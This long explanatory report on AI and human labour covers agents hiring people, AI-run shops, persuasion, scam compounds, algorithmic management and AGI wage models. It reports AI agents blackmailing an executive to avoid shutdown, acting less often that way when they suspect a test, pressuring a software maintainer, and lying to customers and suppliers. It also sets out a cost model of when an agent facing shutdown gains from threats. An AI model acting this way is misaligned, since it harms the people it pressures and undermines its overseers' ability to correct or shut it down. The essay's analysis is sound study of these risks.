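Stock thinks an AI would not need to give orders. He imagines an AI of middling intelligence that deceives people into believing it serves them. It gets them to build power stations, memory and chips, and to mine rare earths because that work is too messy for robots. It also has them install monitors everywhere and hand over control of their weapons. It avoids open conflict because people have nuclear weapons and might do some damage before they lost. Stock points out that people are already doing everything this AI would have them do.

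Coulson expects a master whom people would eventually notice, because it would punish those who refused. In Stock's version nobody would notice, which makes his claim much harder to test. Companies pay people to build data centres because they expect to make money, and they would build the same ones for an AI that wanted nothing. The building boom is therefore not evidence that an AI is directing anyone, but it does suggest that an AI that wanted more data centres could get them without threatening the builders.

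Stock also describes how an AI might get rid of human helpers it no longer wanted, though he does not believe in such doomsday scenarios. The AI would wait a hundred years while people built robots for every job and came to rely on AI for everything, then switch itself off. Stock supposes that 95% of people would die within months, after which the AI would restart and hunt down the survivors. The story requires almost everyone to forget how to farm, and power stations to start up again after years of neglect. Its more convincing point is that being useful protects people only until robots can replace them, and some of those people will be helping to build the robots.

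### The work that robots cannot do yet

Inside a data centre, technicians replace failed drives, trace faulty cables and repair leaks in the cooling system. Electricians maintain the power lines that supply the centre, and crews at power stations deal with worn valves and blocked pipes. Other people build chip factories, service the machines in them, and drive trucks at the mines. Much of this work is irregular, and the next fault may be in a place that nobody designed for a robot to reach.

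Robots are spreading quickly, but most of them don't do the kind of repair work that AI would still need people for. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, more than twice as many as ten years earlier. Most industrial robots repeat a few movements at a fixed spot in a factory, so the count is a poor guide to when a robot will be able to walk into an unfamiliar building and find a leak. A better measure would be how long a power station could run before something broke that only a person could fix.

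Replacing all human workers is also harder than replacing any one of them. A robot that changes hard drives needs motors, bearings and chips. An AI would need more robots to make those parts, mine the materials and repair all the machines. Until machines could do every job in that chain, a fairly small number of people could stop the whole chain by refusing to work.

Those people would have bargaining power. Everyone else would have less protection than Coulson's remark suggests. An AI that needs electricians and chip engineers would also need the farmers, doctors and teachers they depend on, but not necessarily all eight billion people.

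### Hiring people through a website

In February 2026, the website RentAHuman opened with the slogan "physical labor for AI". AI agents can post jobs on it directly through a software connection. The platform holds the payment until the worker has done the job. RentAHuman claims more than 787,000 profiles on its page *Hire humans for any task*, although some may not belong to people looking for work.

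The jobs are small and sometimes strange. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a listing that offered €9 for walking slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and recording a video. Someone did it without learning why. In Budapest, someone earned $70 for standing in a square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". An artist who wanted to try the site had posted that listing.

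Most of the employers seem to be human. The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks publicly listed on 31 May across RentAHuman and two rival sites. All but one were on RentAHuman. The platforms' labels attributed 676 to humans and 72 to agents or bots, and the other 31 were unclear.

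An earlier count, in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026), found that a larger share of listings had arrived through the software connections, 99 of the 303 collected on 20 February, or about a third. But 300 of the 303 were labelled "human", including all 99 of those, so the labels are poor evidence of who is hiring, for workers as well as researchers. Arrival through a software connection doesn't prove that the employer is an AI either, since a person can write a program that posts jobs. Neither study can show how many listings an AI agent posted on its own initiative.

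In February, an agent with a little money and a simple errand would have had plenty of applicants to choose from. The median listing paid $25 and attracted 29 applications, and the 303 listings together drew 50,953. But at the end of May, applications appeared on only 404 of YeckehZaare's 779 tasks.

Only 48.5% of the tasks in YeckehZaare's sample required someone to act in the physical world. Many of the others needed a person with a name and an account. About 31% required workers to prove their identity, and 24% required them to use their own accounts, for example to post something. Agents may need people for such tasks even after robots become more capable, because a robot cannot provide a legal identity.

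The tasks labelled as coming from agents required physical action more often than the human ones (75.0% against 44.7%). They also more often required workers to report back or be available on several occasions (38.9% against 17.3%). This is weak evidence of machine supervision, because the 72 agent tasks came from only 20 requester names, and the second difference reversed when YeckehZaare left out the name with the most agent listings.

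Workers on such a site run the more ordinary risk of doing a job and not getting paid. One of the two researchers behind the February study applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, did it and sent a screenshot as proof. The requester never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar also found that 35 of the 37 listings marked as completed showed no worker as hired. Some of those requesters may have taken the work without paying, or they may have closed the listings.

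### Working for an AI manager

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents with real money, has gone further by putting agents in charge of staff. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. The company gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna sets prices and deals with suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves.

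In August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Many human managers would have acted sooner, but Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and had to be reminded of it first.

The company's café in Stockholm, which opened the same month, has an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini model. Mona obtained the food permits, arranged the electricity and found suppliers, but it could not make coffee, so it hired two people. One of them, Kajetan Grzelczak, saw the advertisement on 1 April and thought it was a joke. He got the job after a half-hour interview with the AI.

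Grzelczak says the pay is good, according to The Standard's *An experimental cafe run by AI opens in Stockholm*. But Mona, the AI that runs the cafe, messages him at all hours of the night, forgets his holiday requests and regularly asks him to pay for purchases himself. He displays some of its stranger orders on a "wall of shame", including 15 kilograms of canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu uses.

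Mona seems to treat Grzelczak badly because it forgets things and has no sense of when people sleep, not because it is trying to dominate him. The treatment still affects him, and an employer that regularly gets staff to cover its costs is shifting its risks on to them, whatever the reason. Mona's budget was also running low. AP's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that less than $5,000 of the original $21,000 or more remained within weeks, although much of the spending was on setting up the café.

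Staff in both places can also appeal to people. Andon Labs legally employs the two full-time workers in San Francisco and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). A member of the company's technical team said it would have stepped in if Mona had set a low salary in Stockholm. The trials show that an AI can recruit and direct people, but they provide much less evidence of how it would treat workers if nobody were watching.

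President Javier Milei of Argentina has announced a law under which AI systems could set up their own companies. These could own assets, hire employees, sue people and donate to political campaigns, according to Varoufakis, who opposes the plan and considers such companies a distant prospect. A worker at one might still be able to claim unpaid wages from its assets, but if the company broke labour law, there might be no human director for a court to jail. The law would also make it easier for an AI to pay people, since it could earn money and spend it on wages without using a human's name.

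### Persuading people

Persuasion is cheaper than payment because it can get people to work for nothing. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

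The donations are stronger evidence than the questionnaire answers, because people gave up something of their own. But most donors probably approve of the cause, and donating takes only a moment, while someone who agrees to repair a machine every night for a month has plenty of time to reconsider. The study doesn't show that an AI could persuade a technician to do something she believes is wrong.

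An AI that needed volunteers would not have to be very persuasive, though, because it could talk to so many people. Suppose each conversation costs ten cents and one person in a thousand agrees to help. Recruiting a hundred helpers would take 100,000 conversations and cost $10,000, or $100 per helper. A human recruiter with the same success rate would give up long before holding that many conversations.

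The AI might also lie. AP reported that an agent running a simulated vending machine business for Andon Labs promised customers refunds that it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices. Such an agent could also mislead workers about what a job was for. The person who circled the square in Porto had no way to check what that job was for. Such deception would wrong workers, but it would not force them to work if they could leave without a penalty.

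### Threatening people

The best-known evidence that AI agents make threats comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments Anthropic published in 2025. Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in fictional office situations. In one, an agent with access to a firm's email learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the agent down that afternoon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

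The researchers had deliberately left the agent few other ways to avoid being shut down, so the percentages do not predict how often an agent would blackmail someone at a real company. The results do show that models from competing developers could find a person's weak point and use it without being told to.

All of those models are now out of date, and Anthropic has since reported that its newer models no longer resort to blackmail in this test. That is encouraging, but newer models are also better at recognising tests, which could partly explain the result. In the original experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55% of the time when it wrote that it believed the situation was real, but only 6.5% of the time when it wrote that it was probably being tested.

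More recent evidence involves a real person rather than an invented office. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs with AI agents, so at least 84% of the runs had none. In one case an agent put pressure on a software maintainer, a person who looks after a piece of shared software and decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused. Pressure can mean anything from nagging to a threat, so this may not have been blackmail, but the maintainer was outside the test and had never agreed to take part.

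The executive and the maintainer each controlled a decision that affected the agent's goals, and the agent could not hire somebody else to make it. The agent was trying to influence that decision, whereas the literal fear of enslavement is about an AI that forces people to work for it.

### Is any of it forced labour?

Forced labour is work that a person does under threat of a penalty and has not volunteered for. People apply for jobs on RentAHuman, often in large numbers, and face no penalty for ignoring them. A requester who takes the work and does not pay has cheated the worker but has not forced her to work.

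Grzelczak applied for his job too, and he can resign. The night-time messages may break Swedish norms about time off, and he should not have to buy supplies with his own money. But if Mona withheld wages he had already earned until he agreed to do more, he would be working under a penalty. Luna did not force anyone to work by dismissing the late worker.

The agents that blackmailed the executive in Anthropic's experiments did not demand any work from him. The agent that wrote to the software maintainer may have attempted coercion, depending on what it said, and if it demanded changes to the software, it was demanding work. But the maintainer refused, so the agent got no work.

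An AI could still cause forced labour indirectly, without threatening anyone. For example, a supplier might lock in its workers to fill a large order that an AI agent placed at an impossibly low price.

### When a threat is cheaper than a wage

A threat seems cheap because the AI pays no wages. But it can fail, and a person who receives one can go to the police, warn the developer or pull out a plug. Let V be what a task is worth to an agent, w the payment for which someone would do it, q the chance that the person gives in to a threat, and L what the agent loses if they refuse and report it. Paying brings in V − w. A threat brings in qV − (1 − q)L on average, so it is the better choice only if

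q > (V − w + L) / (V + L).

If the person would not do the task at any price, the agent gets nothing without a threat, so a threat is worthwhile if q > L / (V + L). The table uses invented figures, including a $5,000 loss from a reported threat.

| Task | Value to the agent | Price | Chance of success that a threat would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| An errand | $1,000 | $25 | 99.6% |
| A job for a reluctant specialist | $1,000 | $900 | 85% |
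| A favour that someone will not sell | $1,000 | None | 83% |
| Leaving the agent switched on | $1,000,000 | None | 0.5% |

To get an errand done, a threat would have to work almost every time to be better than paying $25. A threat makes much more sense against an engineer who is about to shut the agent down and cannot be bribed. An agent in that position may also have little left to lose, which would lower L and make even a threat that is unlikely to work worth trying. This fits the pattern in the experiments.

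For ongoing work, the main drawback of force is that people tend to do jobs such as repairing servers or pruning vines badly under threat. Suppose a data centre earns $5 billion a year and employs 300 technicians at $100,000 each. Their wages come to $30 million a year, while a day's outage costs about $13.7 million. If frightened or resentful technicians caused three more days of outages a year than willing ones, the AI would lose money by forcing them, even if food and guards cost nothing.

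However, an agent that has escaped its developer may have no money to pay people, and may fail the identity checks needed to open an account. It could still try persuasion, but if that failed, threats might be its only remaining option. Limiting agents' access to money is probably worthwhile because it makes it harder for them to gain power over people. But it also removes the least harmful way for them to get human help, so it works best alongside limits on what agents can read about people's private lives.

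## People who use AI to force or exploit the labour of others

Criminal gangs, governments and ordinary companies already force or exploit other people's labour, and some of them use AI to do it. The AI follows its users' instructions. So far AI has mostly made old abuses cheaper to run and harder to escape.

### How much forced labour there is

*Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* puts the number of people in forced labour at 27.6 million on any given day in 2021, the most recent year with global estimates. The ILO produced the figure with the rights group Walk Free and the UN's migration agency, using surveys in 68 countries. Campaigners often cite a total of 50 million people in "modern slavery", but that includes 22 million in forced marriages.

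Governments impose 14% of forced labour, or almost four million cases, and private individuals and companies impose the rest, according to UN News' *50 million people in modern slavery* (2022). Migrant workers are more than three times as likely as other adult workers to be in forced labour.

In a 2024 report on forced labour, the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO) estimated that private forced labour brings in $236 billion a year in illegal profits, 37% more than in 2014. The average is about $10,000 per victim, but profits vary widely by type of exploitation. Forced commercial sexual exploitation accounts for 27% of the victims and 73% of the profits. Based on the number of victims in 2021, that is about $27,000 a year for each person in sexual exploitation and $3,600 for each of the other victims.

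Neither estimate measures what AI contributes. The number of people in forced labour rose by 2.7 million between 2016 and 2021, according to JURIST's *UN agency reports forced labor generates US$236B illegal profits per year* (2024). Chatbots cannot explain that rise, because ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) published more recent evidence on 30 November 2026, in a report that draws on official statistics from 152 countries and more than 1,200 court files. According to Infobae's *La ONU alerta esclavitud digital* (2026), UNODC found that AI can help traffickers write false job offers, pick out likely victims automatically and make fake sexual images to blackmail them with. Global Issues' *Digital tools fuel a new era of human trafficking, UN report reveals* (2026) reports that UNODC sees a "radical transformation" in how traffickers work. The clearest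 numbers concern the internet in general. In Germany, for example, traffickers used the internet to contact 26% of victims of sexual exploitation in 2024, up from 18% in 2022, but nobody knows how many of those cases involved AI.

### What cheaper monitoring does for a coercive employer

An employer who forces people to work has to know where they are, find them if they run, and make them expect punishment. Suppose he holds 200 workers at a remote factory and relies only on guards, so he needs someone at every gate on every shift. Badges that report the workers' location and cameras that raise an alarm when anyone crosses the boundary would let a few guards cover the whole site. As guarding gets cheaper, forced labour becomes profitable in more jobs.

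An employer can extend a worker's confinement well beyond his fence if a camera at the bus station can recognise her face when she runs away, or if her phone is registered in her name. Governments often have access to such systems, but few private employers do unless they have friends in the police.

Software can also predict who will leave. Suppose ten of the 200 workers are planning to run this month and the guards can watch 20 people closely. If they choose the 20 at random, they will catch one of the ten on average. If software ranks the workers by signs such as messages to a relative with a car, and eight of the ten are among its top 20, the guards will catch eight. The other 12 people on the list are planning nothing. A lawful employer could end up in court over so many false alarms, but this one can ignore them.

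Finally, software can impose penalties automatically. A foreman might relent or take a bribe, but a program that docks a day's pay for every unexplained absence does it every time. Greater certainty allows the employer to use milder punishments. Let B be what escape is worth to a worker, F the harm she suffers if the employer catches her, and p the chance that he does. She has reason to stay if

F > B(1 − p) / p.

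To deter escape, a punishment has to be four times as bad as escape is good if the chance of being caught is 20%, but only a quarter as bad if the chance is 80%. An employer who once relied on beatings might therefore manage with fines. His workers would be no freer to leave, but an inspector who checked only for injuries would miss the coercion.

The records could also help the workers. A location log showing that a woman did not leave the site for six months is evidence of confinement that earlier victims could rarely produce. But it is useful only if a court obtains it before the employer deletes it.

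### Scam compounds

Scam compounds are the most severe well-documented case of people using AI alongside forced labour. Recruiters advertise well-paid office jobs abroad. When applicants arrive, gangs lock them in, impose debts they cannot pay, and make them defraud strangers online for 12 to 16 hours a day. Survivors told the UN human rights office about torture, sexual abuse, forced abortions and solitary confinement, according to UN Ghana's *UN report details grave abuses against those trafficked into scam centres* (2026). Some also said border officials had helped the recruiters.

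UN Geneva (2026) cites credible estimates that at least 300,000 people are "working in" scam operations across Southeast Asia, whereas The Brussels Times' *EU, UN raise alarm as human trafficking fuels $37b cyber scam profits* reports UN estimates that more than 300,000 are being forced to commit cybercrime there. UN Geneva's wording is safer, because the compounds also employ managers, guards and some willing scammers. In 2024, 8% of the trafficking victims that authorities detected worldwide had been trafficked for some form of forced crime, up from 1% a decade earlier.

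UNODC estimates that cyber scams in Southeast Asia made $18 billion to $37 billion in illicit profits in 2023. With 300,000 workers, that is roughly $60,000 to $120,000 per worker, many times the average for forced labour. The calculation is crude, but it helps explain why the middlemen who deliver workers to the compounds can get up to $7,000 per person.

The gangs use AI for writing, among other things. Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who was held captive in a compound in Myanmar, told Reuters in 2025 that workers there routinely used ChatGPT to make their messages convincing. *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centers is surging* (Farge, 2026) reports that the UN's migration agency warned in July of a dramatic increase in the number of people forced to work in the compounds. This increase is puzzling because a chatbot can write such messages for a few cents. If cheap robots would remove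 a master's reason to enslave people, cheap chatbots should likewise reduce the gangs' need for captives.

AI may make each captive more valuable to scam gangs. Someone who speaks little English can defraud Americans with a chatbot's help, so gangs can recruit in more countries and earn more from each person they hold. The scams may also require people to make video calls and open bank accounts. If AI later takes over those tasks too, demand for captives could fall. The available evidence doesn't show which effect is stronger.

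These are the clearest legal cases of forced labour. The violence and confinement are a menace of penalty, and people who came for a job that did not exist have not volunteered for the work they are made to do. Some cases may also amount to slavery, since a gang that buys and sells people is using an owner's power, although a payment to a recruiter is not always a sale. In practice, the main dispute is over whether the victims are guilty of a crime. UNODC warns that the authorities may treat them as fraudsters because the work they did under threat was itself criminal.

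### Forced labour and state surveillance in Xinjiang

The best-known accusation against a government concerns Xinjiang, in north-western China, where officials place Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim minorities in jobs on farms and in factories. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app that the Xinjiang police used and found that it fed a central system that collected data from checkpoints, cameras and home visits. The system flagged people for investigation for reasons such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. Police sent some of those people to detention camps.

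The UN human rights office concluded in August 2022 that the region's labour schemes appeared to be discriminatory and to involve elements of coercion. It questioned how voluntary they could be, given their close links to the campaign against extremism, under which the government had detained people on a large scale. The Chinese government rejected the assessment as based on disinformation and lies. It says the camps were vocational training centres, that the people in them have all graduated, and that workers take jobs freely and sign contracts.

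Both legal elements are therefore in dispute. The state pays wages, and nobody has to threaten a worker who already believes that refusing the job could get her detained. The main question is whether she has good reason to believe this. Surveillance makes it harder to answer, because a worker watched by officials may tell a visitor that she came by choice even if she did not. The police system is strong evidence that people in Xinjiang had reason to fear the authorities, but weaker evidence that any particular worker was forced into her job, since the system's known purpose was to find suspects, not to recruit labour.

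### The people who train and clean up AI

AI companies also rely on human labour to make their products. People label images, rate chatbots' answers and sort through violent material so that software can learn to block it. In *AI Will Be Your Overlord*, Jones (2025) mentions the poorly paid "ghost workers" in the Global South who do much of the labelling.

In May 2024, 97 data labellers and content moderators in Kenya wrote to US President Joe Biden that their working conditions "amount to modern day slavery". They said they watched murders, beheadings and child abuse, often for more than eight hours a day, and that many earned less than $2 an hour. They worked for outsourcing companies that served American technology firms.

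Some moderators had already gone to court. Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi, sued Facebook's owner Meta and its contractor Sama in 2022, alleging forced labour and human trafficking. He said recruiters had not told him what he would have to watch. More than 180 other moderators sued in 2023 over the loss of their jobs, and doctors later diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in over 140 of them. Meta argued that it was not the moderators' employer and that Kenyan courts had no power over it. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that Kenyan courts could hear the cases against Meta, but it did not rule on whether anyone had been in forced labour.

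If recruiters hid the nature of the job, the moderators accepted it without accurate information, which supports the claim that they did not take it voluntarily. A penalty is harder to show. Low pay and trauma are not enough, but a threat to cancel a foreign worker's permit or to bill her for her flight might be. The moderators could be called enslaved only in the looser sense, because they went home in the evening and could resign.

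Exploitation is easier to argue than forced labour. Outsourcing companies may pay more than the local minimum wage, as they often reply, but their pay can still be unfair if the work is worth far more than that to the technology companies.

### Warehouses and delivery apps

Far more people are managed by algorithms than work in any of these conditions. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed managers and found that 90% in the United States, 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan worked at firms with at least one algorithmic management tool, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) explain in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire workers, assign tasks, set pay and fire people, and that the practice has spread from delivery to cleaning, care work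 and translation.

Monitoring can lower pay even for workers who are free to leave. In 1984 the economists Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz explained that an employer who cannot see who is slacking has to make the job good enough that workers won't risk losing it. Suppose slacking is worth $5 a day to a warehouse worker. If she has a one-in-100 chance each day of losing her job over it, the job has to be worth at least $500 more to her than her next best option. If a scanner raises the chance to one in ten, $50 is enough, and the employer can cut her wage. In their model, firms also hire more people when labour is cheaper, so some of the unemployed gain from better monitoring.

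Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 food delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, who worked 63 hours a week on average and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. Gig workers in other countries told Human Rights Watch that they spent 30% to 50% of their working hours waiting for orders without pay. A rider who makes €12 for each hour of deliveries but waits 40% of the time earns €7.20 an hour overall. Some workers said that bonuses and ratings pushed them to accept unsafe orders.

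These findings show hardship, but not how much of it algorithms cause. A dispatcher with a telephone could also leave riders waiting unpaid. The evidence for a direct effect is better in warehouses, where software sets and checks the pace of work. In December 2024, staff of a US Senate committee reported that Amazon's own researchers had found a link between the speed of work and injuries, and that the company had rejected the researchers' proposals for reducing the pressure. Amazon replied that the report was factually wrong and relied on outdated information.

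Other studies have found benefits. Keith Chen, a former head of economic research at Uber, and three colleagues studied nearly 200,000 Uber drivers. They estimated in 2019 that the freedom to choose their hours from moment to moment more than doubled the drivers' net benefit from the work, compared with less flexible arrangements. Chen's former job calls for some caution, but the result is plausible for people who fit driving around children or another job. It applies less to a man who rides 63 hours a week because he needs all of those hours. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer service agents as they got an AI assistant that also monitored conversations, but used them to help the agents by suggesting replies. The agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour, the newest of them improved most, and fewer agents quit.

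Couriers and warehouse staff generally take their jobs voluntarily, so the threat of dismissal makes their work forced labour only if the employer uses it to demand something improper, such as illegal overtime. Otherwise the complaint is that they are exploited.

### The law in December 2026

Three new sets of rules cover software that manages people. All three require a human to be involved when a decision made by software causes someone to lose their work, but they protect different workers.

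| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires when software costs someone their work | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | People who work through platforms in the EU | A human must take the decision | Four of 27 countries met the deadline |
| ILO Convention No. 193 | Platform workers, including those who work online | A written explanation and a review with human involvement, if the worker asks | Adopted in June; binding only after a country ratifies it |
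| California's SB 947 | Employees in California | A human must corroborate the software's result | In force from 1 July 2027 |

Under the EU directive, a platform worker is presumed to be an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work. The platform then has to prove otherwise, and the wording of the contract carries little weight, according to Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). Employees are entitled to a minimum wage and sick pay where national law provides them. The directive also bars platforms from tracking workers off duty, predicting whether they will join a union and processing data about their emotional state.

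Governments had until 2 December to put these rules into national law. Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia were on time, and a few others had parts of the rules in place, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports that unions fear some of the late countries will weaken existing protections. Until a late country passes its law, a courier there usually cannot enforce the directive against a private company, because directives generally bind governments. The European Commission can sue late governments, but this can take years.

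The ILO's members adopted their gig-work convention on 12 June by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026) lists the United States and New Zealand among the opponents and notes that the convention covers data labelling and content moderation. It could help people who label images through an app, but it may not help a moderator who works in an outsourcing company's office, because she does not work through a platform. The negotiators ran out of time to finish the non-binding recommendation meant to give governments detailed guidance.

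In *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, De Stefano (2026), who advised the workers' side in the negotiations, points out that the convention also covers the self-employed and gives them a right to withdraw from imminent and serious danger without undue consequences. A rider could therefore stop delivering in a storm, and the platform should not let its software lower his ranking for it. In his reading, the convention does not cover mere job boards. It might still cover a site such as RentAHuman, where AI agents can hire people, because the site handles the payments.

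California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947 on 30 September. The law forbids employers to rely solely on software when they discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a human must check the result against the underlying data or other evidence, and the employer must tell the worker. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the law does not define "primarily", so courts will probably have to define it.

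Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, quotes his complaint that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on firms that used harmless tools. The 2026 law leaves out hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Senator Jerry McNerney's original bill would have banned systems that use workers' personal information to predict what they will do, according to his office's *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*. The final law instead targets employers who act against workers because they predict those workers will exercise their legal rights. A separate law bans AI surveillance tools that infer workers' emotions, with an exception for safety.

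These rules leave gaps. The woman with the handset in the warehouse would be covered in California but not by the EU directive, because her employer is not a platform. A self-employed courier would be covered by the directive but not in California. Human review can also become a formality. A manager who has to check 100 dismissals in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each. If the target was unreasonable, even an accurate check will only confirm that the worker missed it.

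### Why obedient AI would not prevent this

Perfectly obedient AI would not prevent any of these harms or free the warehouse worker whose employer keeps her passport. It could even make coercion easier. Anyone who holds people by force needs help from others, such as guards, who may fall asleep, feel sorry for a prisoner or talk to a journalist. If software replaced some of these helpers, fewer people would be in a position to refuse orders.

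Developers can train AI systems to refuse some requests, which is useful when a request is plainly criminal, such as a demand for fake nude pictures of a named woman. But many steps in trafficking look innocent on their own. An advertisement for an office job in Bangkok reads the same whether or not the job exists. Gangs can also download AI models and remove their safeguards, or use tools that don't require an AI model, such as location trackers.

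An AI system could go further and report abuse. If it found evidence of confiscated passports in a company's files and told a labour inspector, it might free people whom nobody else would have found. But it would be acting against its user on its own judgement, which many researchers want to prevent, and it would sometimes be wrong. As a compromise, legislators could decide which crimes an AI provider must report, and the provider's human staff could check each case first. This would not help the riders in Paris, because offering somebody a badly paid delivery is usually legal.

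## Economic dependence without force

People can lose their independence without anyone threatening or cheating them. If machines did most work more cheaply than people, the machines' owners would have no reason to force anybody to work, and most people would live on whatever the owners or the government paid them. They could spend their days as they liked but would have little say over their income. The closest the labour market has come to this so far is a shortage of first jobs for some young people, and economists disagree about whether AI caused it.

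### Being needed and being redundant

Slaves' work is valuable to their masters, which gives slaves some power even when they have no rights. They can work slowly, break tools, run away or refuse to work. Just after Christmas 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica stopped work and demanded wages. The colonial authorities crushed the uprising and executed more than 300 people, but the revolt helped persuade the British parliament to abolish slavery less than two years later.

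People whose work nobody needs do not have this power. Suppose 100 warehouse workers earn £15,000 a day between them, and their employer makes £15,000 a day in profit. A strike costs him that profit, so he has good reason to negotiate. If he can rent robots to do the work for £16,000 a day, the strike costs him only £1,000 a day. If the robots cost £10,000 a day, he makes more profit during the strike than before it.

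A redundant worker is far better off than an enslaved one as long as she continues to receive an income, because she keeps her family, her vote and her free time.

### Wages when machines can do every job

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models wages in an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to do all economically valuable work with computers. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and a member of an Anthropic advisory council. In his model, computers can do anything people can, but each task uses computing power, or "compute". For physical tasks, compute also stands for the energy needed.

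Suppose it would take ten units of compute to do an accountant's job, and each unit could produce £5,000 worth of goods a year if a firm used it for something else. Employing the accountant frees ten units, so she is worth £50,000 a year to an employer, and competition between employers pushes her wage up to that. In symbols,

W = A × c

where W is her wage, A is the value of a unit of compute, and c is the compute needed for whichever of her possible jobs is hardest for a computer.

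She therefore keeps a job and a decent wage even though a computer could replace her. But her wage stops rising with the economy, because further growth comes from adding computers. If C is the compute needed to replace all workers and Q is the compute that exists, workers' share of all income is at most C / (Q + C). The table shows an economy of 100 such accountants.

| Units of compute | Total income | Total wages | Workers' share |
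|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | £10 million | £5 million | 50% |
| 10,000 | £55 million | £5 million | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | £5,005 million | £5 million | 0.1% |

In the United States, the real share has stayed at around 60% for over a century.

Restrepo expects computers to take over all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and doing science, although people may still do some of it alongside them. Firms might never automate hospitality, crafts or live performance, but only because so many people would be available to do this work that their wages would be too low to make automation worthwhile.

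Restrepo also argues that AGI cannot make workers poorer as a group. If it did, some of them could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce, so total wages must be at least as high as they would have been without it. But people in the zone would need land and energy, and the rest of the economy might outbid them for both. Restrepo admits that this would break the argument, though he expects AGI to increase the supply of such resources. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion* that he compares full automation with none. Today's economy is already partly automated, and people might lose from the move to full automation.

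Even if total wages rose, some workers would lose. Restrepo warns that if AI progresses in sudden leaps, people's wages will drop abruptly once AI can do the last task they did better, while those whose work AI still can't do will earn large temporary premiums. Some American builders may already be earning such a premium. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that construction workers on data centres earn about 32% more than those on other sites.

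The collapse in workers' share could take a long time. By Restrepo's figures, a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second, and all the world's computers together can do about 10²¹. Eight billion brains therefore have between 80,000 and eight million times the computing power of all those computers. If the computers' power doubled every year, they would catch up in about 16 to 23 years. However, an AI may need far fewer calculations than a brain to do the same job, as a pocket calculator does for long division, and wages would then come under pressure much sooner.

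### Who owns the machines

In Restrepo's model, almost all income eventually goes to the owners of computers. If everyone owned an equal share of the computers, people could welcome the decline of wages as a long holiday. But ownership today is very unequal. Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, notes that the richest 1% of American households hold more wealth than the bottom 90%, and estimates, according to Lichtenberg, that 40% of Americans have no meaningful stake in capital markets. Fink, whose company would benefit, wants more people to invest for retirement.

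Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the returns. In the last row of the table, a 1% tax on the owners' income would raise £50 million, ten times total wages. Preventing poverty would therefore be cheap, but making sure the payments continued would be harder.

Alaska shows the difficulty on a small scale. Since 1982 the state has paid every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help balance the budget, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. Alaskans could still vote, and two years later they elected a governor who had promised to restore the full payment. They also had jobs to live on, which people in an automated economy might not have.

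A person who owns shares in the machines is in a stronger position than one who receives a payment, because nobody can halve her holding without changing property law. But she may have to sell her shares in a bad year, and the law can change. Thompson and colleagues warn that extreme inequality could give the shareholders of AI companies overwhelming political power, in which case workers might not even get the wages they receive in Restrepo's model.

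### Could human work keep its value?

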